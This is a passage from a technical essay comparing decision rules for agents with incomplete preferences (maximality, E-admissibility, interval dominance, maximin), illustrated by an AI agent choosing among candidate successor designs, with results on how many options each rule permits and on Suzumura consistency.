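Keep scores only 4 and 6, so the agent strictly prefers the lottery. The lottery dominates Keep for any probability of Successor 2 from 0.2 to 0.5.

### How the rules are related

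In the example, each candidate that passes E-admissibility also passes maximality, and each one that passes maximality also passes interval dominance. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that this holds generally. The argument for a set of utility functions is short:

1. Suppose an option x is not maximal, so that the agent strictly prefers some y to it. If no function in U ties options that the agent strictly ranks, y scores higher than x on every function. No function then puts x top, so x is not E-admissible.
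2. Suppose interval dominance forbids x because y's lowest score is above x's highest. Then y scores higher than x on every function, so the agent strictly prefers y and x is not maximal.

Step 1 needs its condition about ties because u2 would rank Keep joint top on a menu with the improved Successor 4, even though Successor 4, with scores of 8 and 6, dominates Keep. We can avoid this by using only weights strictly between 0 and 1, or by discarding dominated options first, which is close to what Troffaes does. Neither change affects which of the six candidates are maximal or E-admissible.

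Once dominated options are removed, a maximax choice is always E-admissible, because the function that gives it the highest score found anywhere on the menu ranks it first. A maximin choice is always maximal, because an option that beat it on every function would also have a higher lowest score, but it need not be E-admissible. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example in which maximin and E-admissibility permit no option in common. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third pays 0.4 for certain. The event's probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximin permits only the certain 0.4, since each of the other bets might be worth as little as 0.25. E-admissibility permits only the other two, because one of them is worth at least 0.5 whatever the probability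 is. Maximality permits all three.

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the menu has only two options, x and y. If the agent does not strictly prefer y to x, then either every function scores them equally or some function scores x higher. In both cases some function puts x top, because y is x's only rival. The rules can therefore disagree about Keep only if it has at least two rivals.

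They also agree when the menu includes every lottery over its members. We can see why by plotting each option's scores, with u1 across and u2 up:

1. The menu of all lotteries over the six candidates fills a four-sided figure with corners at Successors 1, 3, 2 and 5. Like any menu that includes all its own lotteries, it is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.
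2. If an option x is undominated, the region above and to the right of x contains no other point of the menu.
3. That region is also convex, so a straight line through x separates it from the menu.
4. The line cannot slope upwards, or it would cut through the region. It therefore joins points with equal values of w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2 for some weight w.
5. The whole menu lies on or below the line, so this weight puts x top.

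Keep lies inside the figure, so both rules forbid it once lotteries are available. Both rules also forbid some lotteries. They permit Successors 1 and 2 but forbid a fair coin toss between them, because the coin toss scores 5.5 on both functions and a lottery with a 0.2 chance of Successor 2 and a 0.8 chance of Successor 3 scores higher on both (5.8 and 6).

Schervish and colleagues credit the general theorem to Walley. It holds if the set of functions is convex and includes its boundary, but they show that it can fail when part of the boundary is missing. Their counterexample uses three bets and a set of probabilities that lacks part of its boundary. The third bet would tie for best on the missing part and is best nowhere else, so it is not E-admissible. But no mixture of the other two beats it throughout the set, so it is still maximal. Adding back the one missing point where all three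 bets are worth the same makes the third bet E-admissible, although it changes no strict preference between two options.

### Troffaes's coin

Troffaes compares the rules using an example with a single utility function and uncertain odds, in which someone must choose among six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Decision | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain at 28% | Expected gain at 70% |
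|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

No decision is at least as good as another on both heads and tails, so comparing the gains directly doesn't rule any out. If the person guessed one probability and maximised expected gain, the choice would depend heavily on the guess. Decision 2 is best when the chance of heads is below 2/5, decision 3 when it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and decision 1 when it is above 2/3.

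The rules that use the whole range give the following results:

- Interval dominance permits decisions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. It rejects decision 4, whose expected gain is at most 2.30, because decision 5 guarantees 2.35.
- Maximality also rejects decision 6, since decision 1 has a higher expected gain at every probability in the range.
- E-admissibility also rejects decision 5 and leaves 1, 2 and 3.
- Maximin permits only decision 5, and maximax only decision 2.

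Like Keep, decision 5 is never top but survives every pairwise comparison. It is also the most cautious choice. Surprisingly, someone who wants protection against being wrong about the coin can do better by randomising. Taking decision 2 with probability 0.2 and decision 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected gain of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

### Which functions count

Maximality depends only on the agent's preferences, so every set of utility functions that represents them gives the same result. E-admissibility can depend on which of those sets we use. If the set contains only u1 and u2, only Successors 1 and 2 are E-admissible, because Successor 3 ranks first only under weighted sums of the two, such as their average.

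Levi required convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) drop this requirement. They infer a set of probabilities from the options a person rejects on various menus, and they count it as a strength of their method that this set need not be convex. The general theory in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* coincides with Levi's rule when an agent's probabilities form a convex set, its utilities form a convex set, and every probability is paired with every utility.

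The convex version seems better for choosing a successor. Successor 3 does fairly well on both u1 and u2, and an agent that cares about both would find it odd to be allowed either extreme but not this compromise. The narrower version makes more sense if the functions are rival theories, exactly one of which is correct, and the agent wants an option that might be the best one. Even then, if the agent assigned probabilities to the two theories and accepted a common scale for them, it would maximise a weighted sum, and Successor 3 could rank first.

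We can also make the set larger by adding functions that are not weighted sums of u1 and u2. One such function scores each candidate by the smaller of u1/4 and u2/6. Keep scores 1, Successor 3 scores 5/6, and the others score less. This function never gives a lower score to an option that does better on both u1 and u2. If the set contained every function with this property, Keep and every other undominated option would be permissible, and the two rules would agree on every menu of sure outcomes.

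However, adding this function would change the agent's preferences between lotteries. Under this function, the lottery over Successors 2 and 3 has an expected score of only 0.6, so the agent would no longer prefer that lottery to Keep. Whether Keep is E-admissible therefore depends on how the agent values lotteries, even when the menu contains no lotteries.

### Maximality against E-admissibility

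Troffaes takes the lottery that beats decision 5 as a reason to favour E-admissibility. No lottery can dominate an E-admissible option in this way. Some function scores that option at least as high as every other option, and a lottery's score is an average of its options' scores, so no lottery over the others can score higher under that function.

Bradley, who prefers maximality, rejects the principle behind this argument, which he calls *Mixing*. Under *Mixing*, an option that would be impermissible on the menu of all lotteries is also impermissible on the original menu. Bradley asks why someone choosing from a short menu should care whether its options would be permissible on a longer one. If an agent cannot commit itself to a lottery, it need not count the lottery as an option, and then none of its remaining options is better than Keep.

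This reply is sound, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. A program that can edit its own code can usually also use a random number to choose which successor to install. It need not be unusually resolute to follow through, because maximality permits both Successor 2 and Successor 3 once the number is known. The reply works when the agent has no source of randomness, or when someone else controls the installation and accepts only a definite request.

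A defender of maximality can also question whether the lottery is better than Keep. The agent prefers neither Successor 2 nor Successor 3 to Keep, so preferring a lottery between them to Keep violates negative dominance. But anyone who accepts negative dominance must give up independence, and with it the expected scores that both rules use here.

Maximality and E-admissibility also differ on one of Bradley's conditions on choice, *union consistency*, which requires that an option permissible on each of two menus is also permissible when we combine the menus. If steak is permissible when the only alternative is fish, and when the only alternative is chicken, it should be permissible when all three are available. Maximality always satisfies this condition, because if nothing on either menu is better than an option, nothing on the combined menu is better either. E-admissibility violates it,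 because it permits Keep when the only alternative is Successor 2 and when the only alternative is Successor 3, but forbids Keep when both are available.

How much this counts against E-admissibility depends on what the utility functions represent. Cailloux and Destercke distinguish gaps that reflect missing knowledge of a complete ranking from gaps that are a real feature of the preferences. If some weight w is correct and the agent merely does not know it, Keep is certainly not the best candidate. Averaging over the possible weights does not change this, because the average is another weight. Violating union consistency then seems harmless, because two rivals together can beat Keep at every possible weight even if neither does so alone. If the gaps are real and no weight is correct, requiring a single weight to justify the choice is harder to defend without lotteries. Keep is still worse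 than some available lottery if the agent can randomise, but otherwise choosing Keep violates none of the agent's preferences.

Both rules may permit too many options. Bradley compares a bet that pays £1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads with one that pays slightly more than £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the coin's bias is completely unknown, maximality and E-admissibility both permit the second bet, because it is better if the coin always lands heads. A remote possibility can therefore be enough to make an option permissible that most people would dismiss, unless the agent narrows its set of functions first.

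Schervish and colleagues prove that under maximality, E-admissibility and maximin, no finite collection of bets that the agent would have to accept one at a time adds up to a sure loss. Such a collection is called a *Dutch book*. Because all three rules avoid Dutch books, vulnerability to them cannot be used to choose between the rules.

### The case for and against maximin

Maximin usually gives a single answer, which is convenient for anyone who must act. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) recommends it for decision makers such as health regulators, who may want a conclusion that holds under every probability consistent with the evidence. Maximin also gives each decision a single guaranteed value, whereas maximality and E-admissibility need a further convention to produce one number. However, one extreme function in the set can determine the result, so a broad set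 can make maximin very conservative.

A more serious problem for agents with gaps in their tastes is that maximin compares scores on different functions. Multiplying u1 by ten changes none of the agent's preferences, but it switches the maximin choice from Successor 3 to Successor 2. Successor 2 now scores 10 on both functions, while Successor 3 scores 70 and 5 and Keep scores 40 and 6. Interval dominance and maximax also depend on the scale, and after the rescaling interval dominance permits all six candidates, including Successor 5. These rules make more sense when the gaps come from uncertain probabilities, because a single utility function then puts all the scores on a common scale. For successor choice, the agent would need a reason to compare a point of u1 with a point of u2, and such a reason would already fill many of the gaps in its preferences.

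The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has argued that maximin goes wrong in sequences of choices. We can illustrate this with the six candidates. Suppose the agent can install Successor 3 now or toss a fair coin that selects Successor 1 on heads and Successor 2 on tails. The toss scores 5.5 on every function, so maximin favours it over Successor 3, whose lowest score is 5. But if the agent can still switch to Successor 3 after the toss, maximin requires it to do so whichever way the coin lands, because Successors 1 and 2 each have a lowest score of 1.

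An agent that foresees this would give up 0.4 points on both functions to have the later option removed, since a binding toss would still be worth 5.1. It would also give up points to delay learning how the coin landed until it was too late to switch. Bradley mentions this willingness to give up value to avoid free information as a general fault of agents who violate independence. E-admissibility avoids this fault because a function that ranks a whole plan highest also ranks the rest of the plan highest at every point the agent can reach. The rule therefore never forbids an agent to finish a plan that it permitted the agent to start. It may also permit the agent to switch partway through, which is why some theorists apply a stricter form of maximality to whole plans.

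Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, disputes that a good rule must satisfy consistency conditions of this sort. He argues that an agent facing unclear probabilities should aim for choices that are robust across them, and that which choices count as robust legitimately depends on the menu. The *minimax regret* rule clearly depends on the menu. An option's regret on a function is how far it falls short of the best available score on that function, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

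Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, shows how an irrelevant addition can change the result. An investor compares four stocks under three economic scenarios:

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret | With the fifth stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 71 | 75 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 27 | 27 |

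The rule picks stock 2. A fifth stock then becomes available that pays 100 in the second scenario and nothing in the others. Its largest regret is 49, so the investor would not buy it, but it raises the best available score in the second scenario from 96 to 100, and the choice moves from stock 2 to stock 4. This cannot happen under maximality or E-admissibility, because an option that passes either rule still passes it when other options are removed from the menu.

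Levi's own theory keeps some of maximin's caution without most of these drawbacks. As Schervish and colleagues describe it, the agent first discards every option that is not E-admissible, then applies further considerations, such as security against bad results. If we measure security by an option's lowest expected score, the agent picks Successor 3 from the six candidates and decision 3 from Troffaes's six bets. It does not pick decision 5, which it discarded in the first stage. With utility functions, however, the second stage still requires a common scale.

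### The cost of applying the rules

Choosing from the six candidates takes only a little arithmetic. When a set of linear constraints describes the possible probabilities, finding an option's lowest or highest score means solving a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. Troffaes counts how many programs each rule needs for n options:

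| Rule | Linear programs for n options | For six options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin or maximax | n | 6 |
| E-admissibility | n, each with up to n extra constraints | 6 |
| Interval dominance | about 2n | 12 |
| Maximality | n² − n | 30 |

For E-admissibility, the program checks whether any function satisfies all the conditions for an option to rank top. For Keep, the conditions include w ≤ 1/4 and w ≥ 4/7, so the program has no solution. Finding out which lotteries are permissible as well takes much more computation. In the worst case, it requires n! programs for n options, or 720 for six, although having three E-admissible candidates would reduce the number to at most nine.

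Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation needed to find the maximal options. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) presents an algorithm that first sorts the options by their expected scores under one probability function in the set. The top option is E-admissible and therefore maximal. No option can dominate one that ranks above it, so each pair needs checking in only one direction, and six options need at most 15 programs. This algorithm was the fastest in every scenario they tested. Interval dominance takes little computation and can serve as a first filter, because anything it removes would fail the stricter rules too. In their tests, this filter sped up one competing algorithm but not their own.

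Interval dominance is a much less appealing filter when choices are sequential. Troffaes notes that it is incompatible with *dynamic programming*, which solves a long decision problem by working backwards through its stages and is exponentially faster than comparing every complete plan. For maximin and maximax, *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) describes a method that stops calculating an option's score once it is clear that the option cannot win. The paper finds that this saves time unless the number of constraints on the probabilities is much larger than the numbers of options and outcomes.

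On very large menus, even listing the options is impractical. In *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities*, Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen (2022) study a program that must rank labels by their relevance to an item, such as topics for a document. Ten labels have about 3.6 million possible rankings, so applying maximality by comparing every ordered pair of rankings would take about 13 trillion comparisons. They prove that a comparison between two rankings depends only on the pairs of labels that the rankings order differently, so one calculation can settle many comparisons. They also report that the E-admissible set is harder to compute than the maximal set in such problems, even though it is never larger. An agent that builds its successors from many design choices also faces a very large menu, since every combination of choices is a different candidate.

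## How many successors remain permissible

Maximality permits four of the six candidates and E-admissibility permits three. With 20 yes-or-no design decisions, there would be over a million possible successors, and the rules might permit only a handful or nearly all of them. The number permitted depends on the number of candidates, n, the number of utility functions, d, how far the functions agree, and the shape of the trade-offs between them.

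Only functions that the others do not generate count towards d, so adding the average of u1 and u2 would not raise it.

### Independent scores

The number of permissible successors is easiest to calculate when a candidate's scores on different utility functions are independent and no two candidates tie. Dominance depends only on how each function ranks the candidates, so each function can be treated as a separately shuffled list, whatever continuous distribution the scores follow.

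Let M(n, d) be the expected number of undominated candidates. We can find it one function at a time:

1. List the candidates from highest to lowest on the last function. Only a candidate higher on the list can dominate a given one.
2. The kth candidate is therefore undominated exactly when none of the k − 1 candidates above it beats it on all of the other d − 1 functions.
3. A candidate's place on the list carries no information about its other scores. The kth candidate is thus like a random pick from k candidates scored by d − 1 functions, and its chance of being undominated is M(k, d − 1)/k.
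4. Adding up these chances gives M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n.

*Multivariate records based on dominance* (Hwang and Tsai, 2018) applies the same relation to candidates that arrive one by one. A "record" is a candidate that no earlier arrival dominates.

With one function, only the top candidate is undominated, so M(k, 1) = 1. With two, the formula gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Applying it repeatedly gives

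M(n, d) = the sum of 1/(i1 · i2 · … · i(d−1)) over all whole numbers 1 ≤ i1 ≤ i2 ≤ … ≤ i(d−1) ≤ n.

For six candidates and two functions, the sum is 2.45. The running example has four undominated candidates instead, because u1 and u2 tend to conflict.

To see how fast the sum grows, drop the requirement that the numbers be in increasing order. The sum then becomes (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) raised to the power d − 1, and the bracket is close to the natural logarithm of n. Most combinations now appear (d − 1)! times, once for each order, so the original sum grows like (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!. For 1,000 candidates, the exact and approximate values are:

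| Functions | Expected number undominated | (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)! |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 157 | 94.9 |
| 10 | 765 | 98.7 |

The approximation holds when d is fixed and n is very large, but it is useless for ten functions and a menu of 1,000. With two functions, maximality discards over 99% of the 1,000 candidates on average, and it would leave only about 14 from a menu of a million. With ten functions, it discards fewer than a quarter of the 1,000.

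### When almost nothing is dominated

For two candidates with independent scores, the chance that the first beats the second on all d functions is 1/2^d. A menu of n candidates has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number of pairs in which the first dominates the second is n(n − 1)/2^d. For 1,000 candidates and 20 functions, this is 999,000/1,048,576, or about 0.95. The expected number of dominated candidates is slightly lower, because two rivals may dominate the same candidate. An agent with 20 independent functions can therefore expect to rule out about one of the 1,000 candidates.

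Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that the number of dominated candidates changes sharply around d = (2/log 2) · log n, or about 2.885 log n. As the menu grows, this number increases without limit if d stays well below the threshold and tends to zero if d stays well above it. At the threshold, the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare events, and each dominated candidate almost certainly has only one rival that beats it.

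The threshold for 1,000 candidates is 19.9 functions. With 20 functions, there is roughly a 40% chance that maximality rules out no candidates. With 30, fewer than one menu in a thousand would contain a dominated candidate. A longer menu helps surprisingly little, since even with a million candidates, 40 functions are enough to give roughly the same 40% chance that none are ruled out.

Most candidates become permissible well before this. Ilienko and Jin cite an earlier result that the undominated share tends to 0 if d grows more slowly than log n, and to 1 if d grows faster. For 1,000 candidates, log n is 6.9, and the exact formula gives about 401 undominated candidates with seven functions and 537 with eight.

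### Corners of the convex hull

E-admissibility permits only candidates that score highest on some weighted sum of the functions. If we plot the candidates' scores on u1 and u2, their *convex hull* is the region that a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose. The candidate that scores highest on a weighted sum is the point furthest in some direction between straight up and straight right. Apart from exact ties, the E-admissible candidates are therefore the corners on the hull's upper-right side.

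Suppose the two scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the points lie in a square. *Expected Size of Random Tukey Layers and Convex Layers* (2020) gives Rényi and Sulanke's classic result that the hull of n random points in a polygon with k sides has about (2/3) · k · log n corners. For a square, that is (8/3) log n. By symmetry, a quarter of these face up and to the right, so about (2/3) log n candidates are E-admissible. *Random convex chains through the lens of analytic combinatorics* (Besau and Thäle, 2025) isolates the part of the hull near one corner of a polygon and finds the same (2/3) log n, with a variance of about (10/27) log n.

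For 1,000 candidates, the leading term is 4.6, and the constant term for a square adds about 0.9. An agent with two independent utility functions would therefore have, on average, about 5.5 E-admissible successors and 7.5 maximal ones. On very large menus, E-admissibility permits about two-thirds as many successors as maximality does.

This ratio applies only to evenly spread scores, because E-admissibility depends on the sizes of the scores, not only their order. For scores that follow a bell curve, Har-Peled (2011), in *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls*, cites a result that the hull of n points in the plane has at most on the order of √(log n) corners. The number of undominated candidates still grows like log n, so E-admissibility becomes much stricter than the rule that excludes only dominated candidates as the menu grows. For d > 2 utility functions and evenly spread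 scores, Har-Peled proves an upper bound of order (log n)^(d−1) on both the number of E-admissible candidates and the number of undominated ones.

### The shape of the trade-off

The two rules differ far more when the candidates lie along a curve. If 100 candidates satisfy u1 · u2 = 1, with u1 running from 0.1 to 10, all 100 are maximal, because a higher score on one function always means a lower score on the other. But the curve bends towards low scores on both functions, so every weighted sum is highest at one end. Only the two candidates at the ends, (0.1, 10) and (10, 0.1), are E-admissible.

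The compromise candidate in the middle scores 1 on both functions, whereas a coin toss between the two extremes has an expected score of 5.05 on both. If the agent can randomise, maximality also forbids the middle candidate and the other 97 between the extremes.

If 100 candidates instead lie on the quarter circle where u1² + u2² = 1 and neither score is negative, all of them are still maximal. But this curve bulges outwards, so each candidate also ranks first on a weighted sum of its own, and all 100 pass both rules. For instance, the candidate at (0.6, 0.8) ranks first when the weights on u1 and u2 are 3/7 and 4/7.

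A straight line is the borderline case. If u1 + u2 = 1 for every candidate, all the candidates tie for first place when the weights are equal, so they are all E-admissible, but those between the ends come first only at that exact weighting. Replacing u1 and u2 with their logarithms turns the first curve into such a line. This changes no preference between sure outcomes, but it raises the number of E-admissible candidates from 2 to 100, because an agent with logarithmic functions is more cautious about gambles and no longer prefers the coin toss to the compromise.

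Researchers in *multi-objective optimisation*, the study of problems with several goals, mark this difference by calling an undominated option *supported* if it is best on some weighted sum of the goals and *unsupported* otherwise. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that the literature is inconsistent about whether a weight may be zero. They propose calling an option *weakly supported* if it is best under some set of weights that may include zeros, and *supported* only if it is best under some set of weights that are all positive.

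The distinction makes no difference with two goals and finitely many options, but it can with three goals. In their example, four options have costs of (2, 9, 1), (3, 6, 1), (8, 3, 1) and (6, 5, 1), where lower is better. The last option is undominated, but it is best only when all the weight is on the third cost, where all four options tie. Under E-admissibility, an agent in this position may choose it if and only if the agent's set includes a utility function that ignores the first two costs.

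### Counts from knapsack problems

Real options rarely lie on neat curves, but researchers have counted the undominated options in problems that resemble designing a successor. In a *knapsack problem*, one chooses items, each with a weight and a value, without exceeding a total weight limit. A program choosing which components to install in limited memory faces the same problem. If each item has two values instead of one, many selections are undominated.

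In *Core problems in bi-criteria {0, 1}-knapsack problems*, Gomes da Silva, Clímaco and Figueira (2008) found every undominated selection in several kinds of randomly generated problem. An example with seven items has seven undominated selections, of which only three are supported. Like Keep, each of the other four loses to a lottery over two of the supported ones.

For larger problems, the averages were:

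| Items | The two values of an item | Undominated selections | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Independent | 125 | 15% |
| 300 | Independent | 770 | 7% |
| 500 | Independent | 1,755 | 5% |
| 40 | Opposed | 3,184 | 49% |
| 60 | Opposed | 16,164 | 33% |

In the first three rows, E-admissibility would permit roughly 19, 55 and 86 selections. It is much stricter than maximality in these problems, increasingly so as they grow. The difference is far bigger than the one-third reduction for evenly spread independent scores. Könen and Stiglmayr also say that unsupported options typically outnumber supported ones in problems of this kind.

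In the problems in the last two rows, an item's second value is always 101 minus its first, so all selections with the same number of items have the same combined value and lie on a straight line. The selections with the most items all tie for best under equal weights, which helps to explain the high supported share. Sixty items worth at most 100 each allow only about 6,000 possible totals, and undominated selections with different scores must have different totals on the first value. Most of the 16,164 selections therefore tie with another on both values and add no new trade-off.

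With a third goal, short lists of items also produce many undominated results. *A linear bound on the number of scalarizations* (2013) reports five test problems, each with three goals and three limits. The number of undominated results rises from 9 with ten items, through 61, 195 and 389, to 1,048 with fifty.

### Agreement and conflict between functions

Conflict between the functions enlarges the set, and the opposed values are an extreme example. Hwang and Tsai compare independent scores with scores spread evenly over the region where no score is negative and the sum is at most 1. A candidate in this region cannot score highly on every function, as when the scores depend on shares of a limited resource. For 1,000 candidates and two functions, their formula gives about 55 undominated candidates, compared with 7.5 for independent scores. With five functions it gives about 717 instead of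 157, although the correlation between any two functions is then only −0.2.

Conflict of this kind hardly affects E-admissibility. With two functions, the region is a triangle whose sloping side faces up and to the right. The hull's corners cluster near the two ends of that side, and by symmetry half the corners in each cluster are E-admissible, which again gives about (2/3) log n. Adding the constant term gives about 6 E-admissible candidates out of 1,000, compared with 5.5 for the square. So almost none of the extra candidates that survive maximality rank first under any weighted sum.

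By contrast, if all the functions rank the same candidate first and there are no ties, both rules permit only that candidate. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) measured cases between these extremes in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*. They generated artificial problems in which a design consists of 18 yes-or-no choices that can affect one another, and checked all 262,144 designs in each problem.

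With two functions, the undominated share fell from about one in 10,000 under strong conflict to about one in 100,000 under strong agreement, or from roughly 26 designs to 3. With five functions, it fell from about a tenth of all designs at a correlation of −0.2 to about one in 10,000 at 0.9. (Five functions cannot all conflict strongly, since their shared correlation cannot be below −0.25.) The supported share rose with agreement, and at 0.9 nearly all undominated designs were supported. The choice between the two rules therefore matters less when an agent's functions mostly agree.

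An agent that changes itself one small step at a time has fewer successors to choose from, which makes its present design easier to defend. In artificial problems of the same type, *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts the designs that are not dominated by any design one change away. With two functions, the average count was 82,093 at a correlation of −0.9, nearly a third of all designs, and 672 at a correlation of 0.9. If an agent's functions conflict as strongly as in the first case, maximality may often permit it to keep its present design only because the better ones are several changes away.

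Independence is thus a useful benchmark but a poor description of a real agent. All the functions in an agent's set must agree on every preference it already has, and a more capable successor may do better on all of them. But limited memory or time can force trade-offs between the functions. The share of candidates that are maximal also depends on how the menu was drawn up. If someone has already removed the dominated candidates from a list of 1,000, every candidate left is maximal, however well the functions agree.

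### One maximiser for each completion

Suppose an agent can accept or reject each of m separate changes to itself, and each change adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to its score on each function. The menu then contains 2^m successors. Goyal and Rademacher (2011), in *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima*, prove that if these amounts are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected number of undominated options is at least

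(1/2^(d−1)) · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 100 changes, this gives at least 50 undominated successors with two functions, 1,238 with three and over 245,000 with five. One of their two proofs counts only options that rank top on some weighted sum, so the same bound applies to E-admissibility.

For two functions, we can calculate the exact number of E-admissible successors. On average, the effects of 50 of the 100 changes have the same sign for both functions, so the best successor includes or omits those changes regardless of the weight w on one of the functions. Each of the other 50 changes is worth making only on one side of a particular value of w. As w rises from 0 to 1, the best successor changes once at each of these 50 values, which gives 51 E-admissible successors on average. If the two effects of each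 change follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, the average falls to about 15, and at −0.9 it rises to about 87.

In the worst case, two utility functions are enough to make every successor permissible. For example, ten optional changes could add 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 to u1 and subtract the same amounts from u2. All 1,024 combinations of these changes have different scores on u1, and any gain on u1 is an equal loss on u2, so no combination dominates another. They all tie for first place when the two functions are weighted equally.

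A more general lower bound does not depend on probabilities. A candidate that does best by at least one function in U is E-admissible by definition, so there are at least as many E-admissible candidates as there are functions with different favourites. If we use only weights strictly between 0 and 1, each weighted sum is a completion of the agent's preferences. The rule must therefore permit at least one best candidate for every such completion, whether or not it also permits a successor that keeps the agent's preference gaps.

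This matters especially for self-modification, because a program that can rewrite its own goals may be able to install a maximiser of any function. Suppose the menu includes, for each completion in the set, a successor that will choose perfectly by it. The agent evaluates the results by its present functions, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does, and no successor can do better by a given completion than the one that maximises it. Every one of these maximisers is therefore E-admissible and maximal. Infinitely many weights need not produce infinitely many kinds of behaviour. In the example with 100 changes, they produce only 51 on average, whereas a complete quarter circle of possible results would give a different best successor for every weight.

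The bound counts candidates that score highest on a utility function, whether or not they try to maximise it. A successor might try to maximise u1 but do it badly, because it has too little time or makes mistakes, and another candidate might then score higher on u1. In that case, the successor that tries to maximise u1 might not be permissible under E-admissibility.

### How much the survivors differ

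An agent can have many permissible successors even when the choice between them matters little. If we shrink the quarter circle to a hundredth of its size, all 100 candidates remain permissible, but the choice between them can change either score by at most 0.01 points. By contrast, the choice between just two candidates, successors 1 and 2, changes each score by nine points. Each function's scale is arbitrary, so the agent should compare such a difference with other differences on the same function, such as the gain over its present design.

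In *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, Sayin (2024) finds that in knapsack problems and *assignment problems*, which match people to tasks, unsupported options outnumber supported ones, but the supported ones almost always represent the whole undominated set well. This suggests that in problems like these, most of the extra successors that maximality permits would probably have scores close to those of some E-admissible successor. If so, the two rules can differ greatly in how many successors they permit but much less in the range of results they allow.

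## Underdetermined verdicts and inconsistent verdicts

A rule that lets an agent become any of several hundred very different successors is confused if the agent's comparisons contradict one another, but not if they merely leave some options unranked. Such a rule can look confused in either case because the agent may seem both to want and not to want each successor.

A *completion* of an agent's comparisons is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every judgement that one option is at least as good as another and never turns a strict preference into a tie. The comparisons are *inconsistent* if they have no completion and *underdetermined* if they have more than one.

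A verdict on a menu is underdetermined when it is consistent and leaves more than one option permissible. Gaps in the agent's ranking don't always lead to such a verdict. The agent cannot rank Successor 4 against Keep, but a candidate with scores of 8 and 6 would be better than both, so the agent would have to choose it from a menu of those three.

### Suzumura's theorem

In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that a completion exists if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle of weak preferences in which at least one is strict. To see why such a cycle rules out a completion, suppose A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and C is strictly better than A. A completion would have to keep all three comparisons, but by transitivity the first two imply that A is at least as good as C, which contradicts the third.

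Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, also prove the converse, by a method that amounts to filling the gaps one at a time:

1. Add every comparison that follows from a chain of existing ones. Because no cycle contains a strict preference, none of these additions undoes a strict preference.
2. Take two options x and y that are still unranked, and declare x at least as good as y.
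3. Add what follows from this. Anything at least as good as x is now at least as good as anything that y is at least as good as. This could undo an existing strict preference only if y had already been at least as good as x, and the two were unranked.
4. Repeat until no gaps remain.

This process ends if the menu is finite. The proof for infinite menus requires the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory.

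Mathematicians have known since 1930 that transitive preferences always have a completion. Suzumura's condition is weaker than transitivity, but it is both necessary and sufficient for a completion to exist, so Bossert calls it a "clear and unambiguous dividing line" in *Suzumura‐consistent relations*. An agent that ranks options by unanimous agreement among a set of utility functions has transitive preferences, so its comparisons are never inconsistent, even if it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

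Step 2 could just as well have put y above x. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives the general result that if an agent's preferences are transitive and b is not at least as good as a, some completion ranks a strictly above b. The agent can therefore fill any single gap in either direction. Bossert and Suzumura credit Kenneth Arrow with the stronger result that if the agent ranks no two members of a group of options, every possible ranking of the group is part of some completion.

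Of the 720 ways to rank the six candidates without ties, 90 respect the agent's four strict preferences. Successor 3 comes first in 40 of these, Keep in 20, and Successors 1 and 2 in 15 each. These counts are not probabilities, since there is no reason to treat the 90 orders as equally likely. Successors 4 and 5 never come first, so the candidates that come first in some completion are exactly the four that maximality permits. Allowing ties raises the number of completions to 387. Only nine of the 90 orders come from a weighted sum of u1 and u2, and none of those nine puts Keep first, which is why E-admissibility forbids it.

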